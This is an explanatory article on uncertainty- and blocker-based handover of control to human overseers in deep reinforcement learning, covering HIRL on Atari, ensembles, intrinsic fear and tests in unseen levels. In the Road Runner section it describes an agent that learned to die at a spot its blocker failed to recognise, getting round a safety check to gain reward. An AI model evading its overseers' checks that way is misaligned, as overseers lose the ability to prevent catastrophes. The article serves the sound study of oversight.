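# Uncertainty-triggered handover to human overseers in deep reinforcement learning

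## What it means for a learning agent to hand over control

Uncertainty-triggered handover is a safety arrangement for software that learns how to act. The software, called the agent, chooses its own actions most of the time, but at every step a rule called the trigger determines whether control passes to a human. This human, called the overseer, either watches the agent or stands by to take over. Deferral means that the overseer chooses the action in the agent's place. Researchers have built triggers for agents that play video games, drive simulated cars and move robot arms, and more recently for agents built on language models. The arrangement protects people only if the trigger fires before things go wrong, including when the agent was never shown the danger beforehand.

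### Learning by trial and error

Most of these agents use reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks one of the available actions. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. One example is a robot that delivers parcels inside office buildings. Its state is a camera image, its actions are to move forward, turn left, turn right or stop, and its reward is 1 when it delivers a parcel and 0 otherwise.

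Since the reward comes only at the end of a trip, the agent needs some estimate of how good an action is in the long run. The usual estimate is the Q-value, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

It is the expected total reward if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy π. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a delivery twenty steps away is worth about 0.82 and one forty steps away about 0.67, so the robot prefers the shorter route.

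In a small problem, the agent can keep a table with one Q-value for every state and action. This is impractical with camera images, because the robot hardly ever receives the same image twice. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which computes the Q-values or the policy directly from any image, including images that never occurred in training. The output alone does not indicate whether training included thousands of similar images or none, and much of the work on triggers aims to recover that information.

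An agent that starts without knowledge has to try bad actions as well as good ones. A common method takes the action with the highest Q-value on most steps and a random action on the rest. Suppose a robot spends 1,000 training steps at the top of a staircase, where moving forward means falling, and on 1% of steps it picks one of four actions at random. Even if it never chooses to move forward otherwise, the chance of at least one fall is about 92%. A large penalty for falling does not prevent the first fall, because the agent receives it only afterwards. García and Fernández note in their 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning that an agent exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label it undesirable, and that some of these states are traps that allow no recovery. One of their examples is a helicopter learning to hover, which may crash repeatedly if it acts at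 random.

Ordinary mistakes are acceptable while an agent learns. A robot that takes a slow route loses a few minutes and learns something. A catastrophe is an outcome that is unacceptable even once, because nobody can repair it or because the overseer rules it out. Human demonstrations can give the agent a safer start, but as García and Fernández point out, later exploration still leads to states that no demonstration covers. The agent therefore needs help available while it runs, and a mechanism for deciding when to call on it.

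### What a trigger evaluates

A blocker is a classifier, trained on human decisions, that takes the state and the agent's proposed action and estimates whether the overseer would have stopped that action. If so, the blocker stops or replaces it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained such a classifier on a human's interventions in Atari games. At the staircase, a good blocker would let the robot turn left but not roll forward, whatever the robot's Q-values. But the classifier depends on its training examples, which include no blocked falls if the overseer who supplied them never worked in a building with stairs.

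An uncertainty trigger evaluates the agent's own knowledge, so it matters which kind of uncertainty it measures. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, and more data does not remove it. The robot may learn that the lift is full one time in five, but never whether the next one will be. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. For example, the robot does not know whether its wheels will grip a type of floor it has never crossed, but a few crossings would settle it. Handover makes most sense for epistemic uncertainty, since the overseer cannot predict whether the next lift will be full either.

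The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is ensemble disagreement. The designer trains several networks separately, often on different random samples of the same data, and the agent hands over control when their outputs for the current state differ too much. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer where data are plentiful, so disagreement suggests that the current state is unfamiliar. But the networks can also agree where they have no data. Five networks trained only on flat floors, for example, may all make the same mistake on other surfaces.

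A novelty trigger measures how far the situation lies from past data instead of relying on the agent's estimates. García and Fernández describe their own version, which stores past states as cases and follows a teacher's advice when the nearest stored case is further away than a fixed limit. They report that advice may come too late to help once the distance passes the limit, so a later version gradually raises the probability of following the teacher as the distance nears it. In practice uncertainty and novelty overlap, because many designers measure novelty by the disagreement of an ensemble. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) does this for robot arms, where distance from past data is hard to measure directly.

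Uncertainty and novelty don't always coincide with danger. Suppose the delivery robot learned in buildings where every floor was flat, and in a new building it reaches the top of an unlit staircase leading down. The camera shows a dark rectangle on the floor, similar to the dark doormats the robot crossed thousands of times in training. All the networks give "forward" a high value and a stored image closely matches the new one, so neither trigger fires and the robot falls. A second robot with the same software enters a flat lobby with a brightly patterned carpet. Its networks give conflicting values and the image resembles nothing in storage, so an overseer is called to a robot that is safe.

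In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) plotted an ensemble's uncertainty in a driving simulator against the moments when a human expert chose to step in. When the car in front made a sudden right turn, the human judged that the agent needed help, but the uncertainty stayed below the threshold. On a later curve, the uncertainty crossed the threshold even though the agent was driving correctly. This is evidence that an uncertainty threshold can miss needed handovers and trigger unnecessary ones, but it is little evidence of how often either happens, because it comes from two trajectories that Cai and colleagues chose to motivate a rival method. They also smoothed the curves over twenty steps, which could have flattened a brief spike.

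Familiar situations can also be dangerous. Hoque and colleagues give the example of a robot moving a spoon close to a person's mouth. The robot may have been in this position many times, but the movement still leaves little room for error. A trigger based only on novelty would not fire in such a familiar situation.

### Who decides when to hand over

In a human-gated scheme, the overseer watches the agent and steps in at will. In an agent-gated scheme, which roboticists call "robot-gated", the agent runs unwatched and asks for help. Both date from the 1990s. In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*, Clouse and Utgoff (1992) let a human teacher monitor the learner and supply an action whenever the teacher thought it necessary. Clouse's dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), also had the learner ask for help, using an algorithm called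 Ask for help. The learner either spread its requests evenly over training or asked when its highest and lowest Q-values were nearly equal. According to García and Fernández, the second method gave odd results in mazes because a wrong turn adds only the few steps needed to go back, so the true Q-values are close together even for an agent that has learned the maze perfectly.

Cai and colleagues write both schemes as a gate that outputs 0 or 1, but the two gates use different information. A human deciding whether to take over can consider the state, the agent's action and what the human would have done instead. An agent deciding whether to ask the human to take over has only the state and its own action. The agent can compare its action with the human's only after the human has taken over, and in Cai and colleagues' method it takes control back when the difference falls below a set limit.

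The human gate is better informed, but it requires someone to watch all the time, and Hoque and colleagues add that it scales badly when a small staff oversees a large fleet of robots. People are also imperfect detectors. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports intervention data in which the agent's actions, relative to the best available ones, were about as good at the steps where people intervened as at the steps where they did not. People took over after progress had stalled or reversed. They seem to react to a run of poor steps, which works when a robot is struggling with a peg but is too slow when it could fall down the stairs. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) adds that a person may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to a critical failure, even if they would never have carried it out themselves.

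With agent gating, the overseer does not have to watch constantly, but if the trigger fails to fire when it should, no one is watching to catch the mistake. A blocker belongs partly to both schemes, because it learns from an overseer who watches constantly and then runs without one. It may inherit that overseer's late reactions and blind spots.

Some systems have no gate that switches control between the human and the agent. *BlenDAgger* (2026) sorts earlier methods into human-gated and robot-gated, but its own method continuously mixes the human's correction with the agent's action. This suits a human whose hand is already on the controls, but it doesn't address how an agent running alone should get a human's attention.

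### Misses, false alarms and rare dangers

A trigger can fail by not firing at a dangerous step, which is a miss, or by firing at a safe step, which is a false alarm. The miss rate is the fraction of dangerous steps at which the trigger does not fire, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of safe steps at which it does. The query rate is the fraction of all steps at which the agent asks for help. Most triggers compute a score and fire when it exceeds a threshold, so a designer can lower the threshold to reduce misses, but this increases false alarms.

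How worthwhile it is for an agent to hand over control depends on how rare danger is. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 steps, of which 100 are dangerous, and its trigger has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On average, it would hand over control on 95 of the dangerous steps and about 10,000 safe ones.

| | Trigger fires | Trigger stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous steps | 95 | 5 |
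| 999,900 safe steps | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The overseer receives about 10,000 alarms, and fewer than 1 in 100 are real. If the robot takes ten steps a second, the run lasts about 28 hours, with an alarm every ten seconds. An overseer who needs ten seconds to assess each one is back to watching the robot full time, and will probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before the run ends.

The five misses are worse if each is a catastrophe. If misses are independent, the chance of getting through 100 dangerous steps without one is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. To raise that chance to 99%, the designer would have to cut the miss rate to about 1 in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 dangerous test steps without a miss.

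The dangerous steps used to test a trigger will mostly show dangers that people already know about. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations met in training and those met later. It occurs when the robot moves to a new building, but also when the agent itself improves, because a better policy reaches places that the old one never did. These new situations may include a novel catastrophe, one unlike any example on which the agent or its trigger was trained. If 10 of the 100 dangerous steps are novel in this way, and the trigger misses 6 of them and 5% of the other 90, it misses between ten and eleven in total. That is about double the 5 it would miss if all 100 were familiar, but a test on familiar dangers would still show a 5% miss rate.

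Controlling the query rate does not solve this. Hoque and colleagues let the user choose the share of steps on which the robot asks for help, and set the thresholds from past scores to match that share. This keeps the workload near a manageable level, but an agent that asks on 1% of its steps can still make all of those requests on patterned carpets.

Much stronger assurances exist in theory. Cohen and Hutter prove that an idealized agent that can defer to a mentor (a human or trusted policy that chooses the action when the agent asks) will avoid causing unprecedented events with a probability that the designer can set arbitrarily close to 1. The proof relies on assumptions about the agent's models of the world that an agent built from a deep network may not satisfy. Researchers have yet to establish which of these assumptions deep networks fail to meet, and how often the triggers built so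 far miss kinds of danger that were absent from training.

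## A blocker trained on a human's interventions in Atari games

In 2017 Saunders and colleagues tried to train deep reinforcement learning agents without a single catastrophe. The human overseer decided which actions counted as catastrophic. They tested the method on three Atari games, where failures did no real harm and they could count every one.

### From human overseer to blocker

Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL) places the overseer between the agent and the game. At each step the agent observes the state *s* and proposes an action *a*. The overseer lets acceptable actions through. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action *a\** to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty *r\** in place of the game's reward. The penalty teaches the agent to stop proposing the action.

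Saunders and Sastry acted as the overseers themselves. For about 4.5 hours they watched an untrained agent play a slowed-down game, while the software stored each pair (*s*, *a*) with a label for whether they had blocked it. They then paused the game and used these labels to train the blocker, a convolutional network (a type of neural network suited to images). It took the colour screen and the proposed action as input. The Pong blocker had only two convolutional layers of four filters each, while the blockers for the other two games needed four layers of sixteen filters.

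The network gives each action a score between 0 and 1. Because Saunders and colleagues wanted practically no misses, they advise starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it only until the agent can learn the game.

The blocker also needs a substitute for each action it stops. In Pong it replaced every blocked action with moving the paddle up, and in Space Invaders it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again until it picked an action the blocker accepted. The blocker never stopped the action it rated least likely to be catastrophic, even if it also rated that action dangerous, so that the agent always had a move available.

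Once the blocker was ready, the overseers left. The agent kept learning for another 12 to 24 hours with the game running at full speed and the blocker checking every action. Saunders and colleagues intended the blocker to stay permanently, because an agent that explores at random or forgets what it has learned can propose a catastrophic action at any time.

### Catastrophes that one move can prevent

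Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe. In Pong, where the agent slides a paddle up and down to return a ball, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at descending aliens from behind barriers, the catastrophe was shooting those barriers. In Road Runner, where a bird flees from a coyote, it was losing a life on the first level.

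They chose these outcomes because all three are "locally avoidable", meaning that the agent can still prevent them just before they happen. For example, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone only has to move up. A last-moment move may not prevent a lost point in Pong, because the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. An overseer who wanted to prevent lost points would have to be good at Pong and notice mistakes long before their effects, but an overseer preventing locally avoidable catastrophes only has to recognize when one is about to happen.

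The choice also made the blocker's task easier, since everything it needed was visible on the current screen. Many real dangers are harder to block. A car on an icy road, for example, has to brake long before it reaches an obstacle, so a blocker that recognises only imminent collisions would react too late. Saunders and colleagues note that driving involves both locally avoidable catastrophes, which can be prevented just before they happen, and ones that require earlier action. They expect their scheme to be more useful for the locally avoidable ones.

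### Results in the three games

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Under HIRL they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, HIRL reduced the death rate from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames in a training run of many millions.

Saunders and colleagues also tested the Pong blocker on agents it had not been trained with, including agents with a different learning algorithm and a "catastrophe loving" agent that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every attempt. However, whether a state in Pong is catastrophic depends only on the paddle's height, so even a hostile agent has no unfamiliar way of reaching one. The result shows that a blocker can be completely reliable for a danger with one simple visual sign,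 but it is weak evidence about dangers that take many forms.

The clean record in Space Invaders took extra work. After the overseer had blocked a few shots at the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it, and for many episodes it never moved under the middle or right barrier. Collecting examples of shots at those two would have taken the overseer an estimated 70 hours of labelling. Saunders and colleagues avoided this by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right. This worked because they already knew which dangers were missing from the data and could place the agent next to them, neither of which would be true for a novel catastrophe.

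### Why a penalty alone did not work

The agent might not need a permanent blocker if a large enough penalty could teach it to avoid catastrophes. To test this, Saunders and colleagues trained comparison agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. Such an agent has to cause a catastrophe before it can learn from the penalty, but it could in principle stop after a few. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty was no larger than an ordinary reward and the comparison was less fair.

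These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not seem to be falling to zero in any of the games. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a fully trained Pong agent still proposed catastrophic actions while the blocker was stopping them. They varied whether the agent chose actions at random according to its policy's probabilities or always took the most probable action, and whether its network continued to learn.

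| Choice of action | Network still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by the policy's probabilities | Yes | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable | Yes | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random, by the policy's probabilities | No | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | No | 0 (0) |

When random choice was removed and learning continued, the agent attempted catastrophic actions more often, about once every 13 episodes, so random choice was not the main cause. Switching off learning lowered the rate both with and without random choice. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3 during further training. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent was forgetting that these actions were bad and had to try them again to relearn it.

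Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had already described the problem and named it after Sisyphus, who was condemned in Greek myth to roll the same boulder uphill forever. They studied deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values and usually train on a store of recent experiences. Once the agent avoids a catastrophe, new safe experiences gradually replace the old catastrophic ones in the store. Each update then adjusts the whole network to fit the safe experiences, and nothing keeps the Q-values low in states that no longer appear. Storing every experience does not solve the problem, because catastrophes become a vanishingly small share of the data. A table of Q-values avoids the problem, since changing one entry does not affect the others.

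Their simplest demonstration is a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, moves left or right by about 0.01 per turn, and receives a reward equal to the position. The episode ends if the player falls off either end. A good policy goes right when low on the hill and left when close to the top. The deep Q-network quickly found such a policy, but with further training it began to move right in every position, and the player fell again.

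As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues proposed "intrinsic fear". They train a second network, the fear model *F*, to predict the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. Its training data come from two separate stores, one for safe states and one for the states that preceded past catastrophes. Half of each training batch comes from the danger store, so old catastrophes never fade from the data. The agent then learns from the modified target

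$$y_t^{\text{IF}} = y_t - \lambda F(s_{t+1})$$

where *y* is the usual target for the Q-value and λ sets the strength of the fear. They also prove a limit on what this caution costs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate and the best policy is in dangerous states with probability at most ε, then the average reward falls by no more than λε.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, required an earlier warning. With a warning period of five steps, some agents kept failing because the fear model reacted only when it was too late to keep the pole from falling, so Lipton and colleagues lengthened the period to 20 steps. This is again the problem of locally avoidable catastrophes, since a warning helps only while some action can still prevent the catastrophe.

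Intrinsic fear doesn't replace a blocker, because the fear model learns only from catastrophes that have already happened. Other rewards can also outweigh the penalty. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than ordinary ones but died about as often, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that they were trading lives for points. A blocker prevents this trade whenever it recognises the dangerous action.

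### How an agent found the blocker's errors

Road Runner has a well-known flaw that rewards dying. If the bird dies at the right moment on the first level, the agent repeats part of that level, where it earns more points than on the unfamiliar second level. Reinforcement learning agents often get stuck there, though a human player never would. The agent therefore had an incentive to cause the deaths that the blocker was supposed to prevent.

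An early version of the blocker eventually failed. For millions of frames the agent rarely died. The blocker's misses caused a few spikes in the death rate, but these came with lower scores, so the agent had no reason to repeat them. After 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent now ran along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker still stopped the usual way of dying for points, but it did not recognise this one. In preliminary experiments, agents had found other gaps in an even earlier blocker.

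Ordinary learning is enough to explain how the agent defeated the blocker without planning to. Suppose there are 100 ways to die for extra points and the blocker recognises 99 of them. An agent that tried them all equally often would succeed in 1% of its attempts. But each blocked attempt brings a penalty and the unblocked one brings points, so the agent gives up the 99 and repeats the one that works. The blocker then misses nearly every attempt, although its network has not changed. Saunders and colleagues compare this to a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a classifier to make mistakes.

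A test on recorded data can't detect this effect, because the records come from an agent that had not yet found the gap. The death rate depends both on how often the agent attempts a fatal action and on how often the blocker fails to stop it. The study does not separate the two, so the death rate can't be read as the blocker's miss rate.

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then trained the blocker again. The average death rate dropped from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The researchers presume that the early blocker failed because the top of the screen looks different from the places where the bird usually dies. The improvement suggests that mislabelled frames were at least part of the problem, since the corrections added no new frames. The experiment can't show how much of the failure came from novelty and how much from bad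 labels. The overseers discovered the gap only because the bird had died there many times, which in a real task would mean that many catastrophes had already happened.

### The cost of watching

Human time is the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time *C* that an overseer needs to produce a training set for the blocker as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

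Here *t*<sub>human</sub> is the time the overseer needs per observation, *N*<sub>cat</sub> is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the overseer has to view per catastrophic one. In Pong these values were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations. Their product is about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

The value of ρ was this low only because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. After 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had avoided the zone that well from the start, perhaps after training in a similar game, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days of continuous watching, or eleven months of eight-hour days. Even at about 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders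 and colleagues give as the limit of human speed, it would have taken two weeks of continuous watching.

Training a blocker for a safer agent therefore takes more human time, because the agent provides fewer examples of what to block. Dangers that appear late in training also mean a human must watch for longer. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, an agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching it would take at least a year.

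When the blocker works, it saves a lot of human time. In a 2018 extended abstract of the study, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, and that watching the whole training run of 5 million frames would have taken 125 hours. At the same rate per frame, the whole run would take 500 hours, but 125 is right if the agent acted on every fourth frame, as its settings suggest. The abstract covers only Pong and Space Invaders, and omits Road Runner, where the scheme failed to eliminate catastrophes.

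### When the overseer can take a break

Saunders and colleagues propose, among other remedies, calling the human only when needed. The overseer could rest while the agent is far from danger or in areas where the blocker is known to be reliable, and return when the agent approaches something new, such as the door to an unvisited room in Montezuma's Revenge. If the task can wait, the software could instead delay any action that might lead to an unfamiliar state until a person has judged it.

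Because their goal is zero catastrophes, Saunders and colleagues require that a rule for calling the human never miss a novel catastrophe. It must either block the action itself or make sure that the human is watching. The blocker would then no longer have to recognise every danger, as long as the rule recognised every situation in which the blocker is unreliable. Saunders and colleagues did not build such a rule, so nobody knows whether one would have called the human as the bird ran along the top of the screen.

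Looking back in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that it might not be possible to hand over fully to the blocker in many domains. If the agent meets some situations only late in training, either a human must watch the whole time or the system needs a way to detect new situations and bring the human back. He would have preferred an agent that recognises novel situations and asks for feedback only then.

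### Better training data and looking further ahead

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to train a better blocker with less human time. A network first learns to predict the result of each action. The agent plans with these predictions, and good trajectories from this phase give a second, ordinary learner a head start. A human blocks unsafe actions for at most 1,000 steps, and a blocker trained on those steps then takes over.

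The tests used two small puzzles. In GridWorld, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid with fire on some squares, and in Island Navigation, it has to stay out of the water. The table gives the number of catastrophes during training.

| Method | GridWorld | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary learner with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planning method | 49 | 100 |
| Planning method with blocker | 7 | 22 |

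Combining a blocker with planning works best, but much of the improvement comes from planning. In Island Navigation, planning without a blocker prevented more catastrophes than a blocker without planning. Prakash and colleagues explain that the agent learns to avoid bad states sooner and so stays safe even where the blocker fails.

The blocker failed despite strong test results. For Island Navigation, Prakash and colleagues measured recall, the share of dangerous actions that the blocker catches, on data they had kept out of training. With 1,000 steps of human labels and data from the planning method, recall was 100%, but an agent guarded by a blocker with this much training still entered the water 22 times. Recall was also 100% with 500 steps of labels but 92% with 750, and such jumps suggest a small test set. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that a blocker is hard to train for states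 the agent has never met. Later researchers have tested blockers in game levels that were absent from training.

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) takes the restriction to locally avoidable catastrophes as its starting point. Its method trains an ensemble of four blockers and several networks that predict how the environment will respond. Before each action, the software simulates the next several steps under the agent's current policy, and the blockers rate each one. If the highest average rating exceeds a threshold, a planner searches the simulated futures for a safer sequence of actions and carries out its first action.

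Xu and colleagues tested this with two versions of a game in which a puck has to reach a target without touching a barrier. The puck can stop within a single step in one version, but needs about a dozen steps to stop from full speed in the other because its brakes are weak. They also ran their own adaptation of HIRL with the same blockers but no simulation. HIRL protected the puck with strong brakes but did not reliably protect the one with weak brakes, and it also fell short in three simulated robot tasks. With the simulated look-ahead, there were almost no catastrophes in either version of the puck game.

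The human work took only about 3 hours for the puck games and a robot arm and 5 hours for a four-legged robot. The overseer only had to mark contact with the obstacle, which took about 0.1 seconds per label. Xu and colleagues also lowered ρ on purpose by starting some episodes right beside the obstacle and hiding the collision penalty so that the agent would not learn to avoid the obstacle during the labelling phase. Like the extra starting positions in Space Invaders, this requires knowing the danger in advance. It also requires an environment in which collisions do no harm. Looking ahead lets the blocker act earlier, but it still has to recognise the danger when it appears in the simulation.

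### Learning from takeovers on real robots

By 2026 researchers were using human takeovers on physical robots in much the same way. *ValueFormer* (2026) describes a failure detector tested on recordings of one robot task in which a human had taken over 333 times. When trained only on manual annotations, the detector flagged 35% of the robot's mistakes before the operator reacted. Adding labels from takeovers raised this to 95% at the same false-alarm rate of 5% of frames, and doubled the typical warning time from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds. The detector still gave no timely warning of one mistake in 20, even though it had been trained on this task. The true share could be higher, because the test counted a mistake only when the operator intervened and so left out any danger the operator overlooked.

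*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses human takeovers to steer a robot hand without blocking its actions. A network predicts the probability that the operator will take over at the next step. The robot's policy receives a penalty for heading towards states where a takeover is likely, and another when an ensemble disagrees about what will happen next. The method resembles intrinsic fear, but the network learns from a human who steps in before the failure, so the hand does not have to drop an object first. When the robot learned to open a drawer, the operator controlled 1.8% of the steps near the end of training, compared with 11.3% for a similar method without the predictions. Yin and colleagues used one operator and one training run per method for each task. The operator intervened only when the robot was about to drop the object or leave its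 workspace, so the predictions cover those two known failures.

Other systems also make the corrections themselves. *UniIntervene* (2026) criticises earlier methods for leaving the decision to intervene with the human operator. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) train a second agent that chooses between letting the robot's policy continue, guiding the arm back towards a demonstrated movement, and running a preprogrammed routine. The agent is rewarded for success at the task and penalised each time it uses help. Across five tasks with a real robot arm, the human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for a standard method in which an operator makes the corrections. The average success rate rose from 83.67% to 89.67%.

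These numbers measure task progress and human effort. Lin and colleagues do not test whether their second agent recognises an unfamiliar danger, and they keep a human override for safety outside the learned system. An override protects the robot only if someone is ready to use it, and in the 2017 formula for human labour, most of the labour was time spent watching, whether or not the overseer had to step in.

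## Ensembles and blockers in levels the agent has never seen

Saunders and colleagues used their blocker to guard agents in the same Atari games that had supplied its training data. In *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested blockers and ensembles in new levels, to see whether an agent that has met a danger in a limited number of training levels will avoid the same danger elsewhere. Only the danger's surroundings changed, so these experiments are an easier test than a new kind of catastrophe would be.

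### Why separately trained networks disagree

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines a deep ensemble as several networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. The seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' outputs.

Training adjusts the weights only to reduce errors on the training data. Many different settings of the weights fit those data about equally well, and the starting weights influence which setting each network reaches. A small example with curves shows the effect. Suppose the data consist of two points, with a correct output of 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1. Every curve of the form

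$$f(x) = x + c\,x(x-1)$$

passes through both points, whatever the value of *c*. Suppose five networks end up with *c* at −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. They agree exactly on the two data points. Halfway between them, at *x* = 0.5, the outputs range from 0.45 to 0.55. At *x* = 3, well outside the data, they range from 1.8 to 4.2. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses this relation between sparse data and high uncertainty to detect unfamiliar states.

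But the spread at *x* = 3 depends only on how much *c* varies among the five networks. If the training method tends to produce nearly straight lines, all five may have *c* close to 0 and output about 3, even though the data are also consistent with a true value of −10.

There is also theoretical reason to doubt that the spread of predictions across an ensemble of large networks measures uncertainty. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) analyses random feature models, simplified stand-ins for neural networks, with more adjustable weights than data points. If the features follow a normal distribution, the variance of an ensemble's predictions is proportional to that of Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that many researchers treat as the gold standard for uncertainty. Without that assumption, the two variances are no longer proportional.

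For a reinforcement learning agent, the outputs can be Q-values. With *N* networks, the spread for action *a* in state *s* is the standard deviation

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Q_i(s,a)-\bar{Q}(s,a)\right)^2}$$

where the barred *Q* is the average of the *N* values. Suppose an agent in a platform game receives a reward of 1 for reaching a coin, five networks estimate the Q-value of jumping, and the trigger fires when the standard deviation exceeds 0.1.

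| What lies ahead | Five Q-values for jumping | Mean | Standard deviation | True value | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gap like many in training | 0.81, 0.79, 0.80, 0.82, 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.014 | 0.80 | Silent |
| A moving platform, new to the agent | 0.90, 0.35, 0.70, 0.10, 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.50 | Fires |
| Lava the colour of ordinary ground | 0.80, 0.82, 0.79, 0.81, 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.014 | 0 | Silent |

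The grey lava produces the same standard deviation as the familiar gap. All five networks learned from levels in which grey ground was safe, so they make the same mistake. Adding more networks trained on the same levels would probably not help.

### Lava in new grids

Kenton and colleagues' simplest environment was a five-by-five grid with some walls, one lava cell and one goal cell. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava, and the episode ended with no reward after 50 steps. Entering the lava counted as a catastrophe, and running out of time as an acceptable failure. The agent saw the whole grid in a version called Full, but in Reveal it saw only a three-by-three area at first and uncovered the rest by moving around.

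The agents trained for a million episodes on between 1 and 1,000 grids. They then played new grids that differed only in how the cells were arranged, without learning or exploring further. The baseline was a single deep Q-network. One alternative averaged the Q-values of nine separately trained networks and took the action with the highest average. Another took a majority vote among the nine, and a third used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one detail.

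Averaging the ensemble's values requires no trigger or human. It protects the agent when only a few networks are wrong. For example, if one network gives the step into the lava a value of 0.9 and the other eight give it −0.8, the average is about −0.61 and the agent goes elsewhere. In one of the new grids, one of the nine networks would have moved left into the lava on its own, but the average favoured a safe action.

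Kenton and colleagues also trained a blocker, this time without human labels. During training, the software recorded every state and action and whether a catastrophe followed, and a separate network learned to predict catastrophes from these records. In the new grids, the blocker first checked the agent's preferred action. If the predicted probability of catastrophe was above a threshold, such as 50%, it checked the action with the next highest Q-value. If it rejected every action, the episode ended. In a real system, that would be a natural moment to call the overseer.

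The single network sometimes entered the lava in new grids even after performing almost perfectly on 1,000 training grids. Kenton and colleagues plot the catastrophe rates on an axis from 0 to 9% of new grids in Reveal. Most of the alternatives had lower rates than the single network, including after training on very few grids, but they did not eliminate catastrophes.

With more than 100 training grids, the agent with a blocker entered the lava less often than the single network, but it also reached the goal in fewer new grids. Kenton and colleagues suggest that false alarms stopped some episodes too early. But in a later post, their research group at Oxford, OATML (2019), reports that the modifications did not reduce the share of grids solved, so the size of the drop may depend on the details of training.

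More training levels might solve the problem in a world this simple. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier study of similar grids in which agents generalised perfectly after training on 10,000 of them, although that study did not measure safety. A simulator can easily generate that many small grids, but this approach would be harder to apply to city streets because nobody can list all their possible arrangements.

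### Dangers that take several steps in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in the style of Sonic. Its software generates the levels, so researchers can control how many an agent sees in training. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, each level has a single coin at the end and fixed and moving obstacles on the way, and touching an obstacle kills the agent. The coin is the only source of reward. A level also ends after 1,000 steps.

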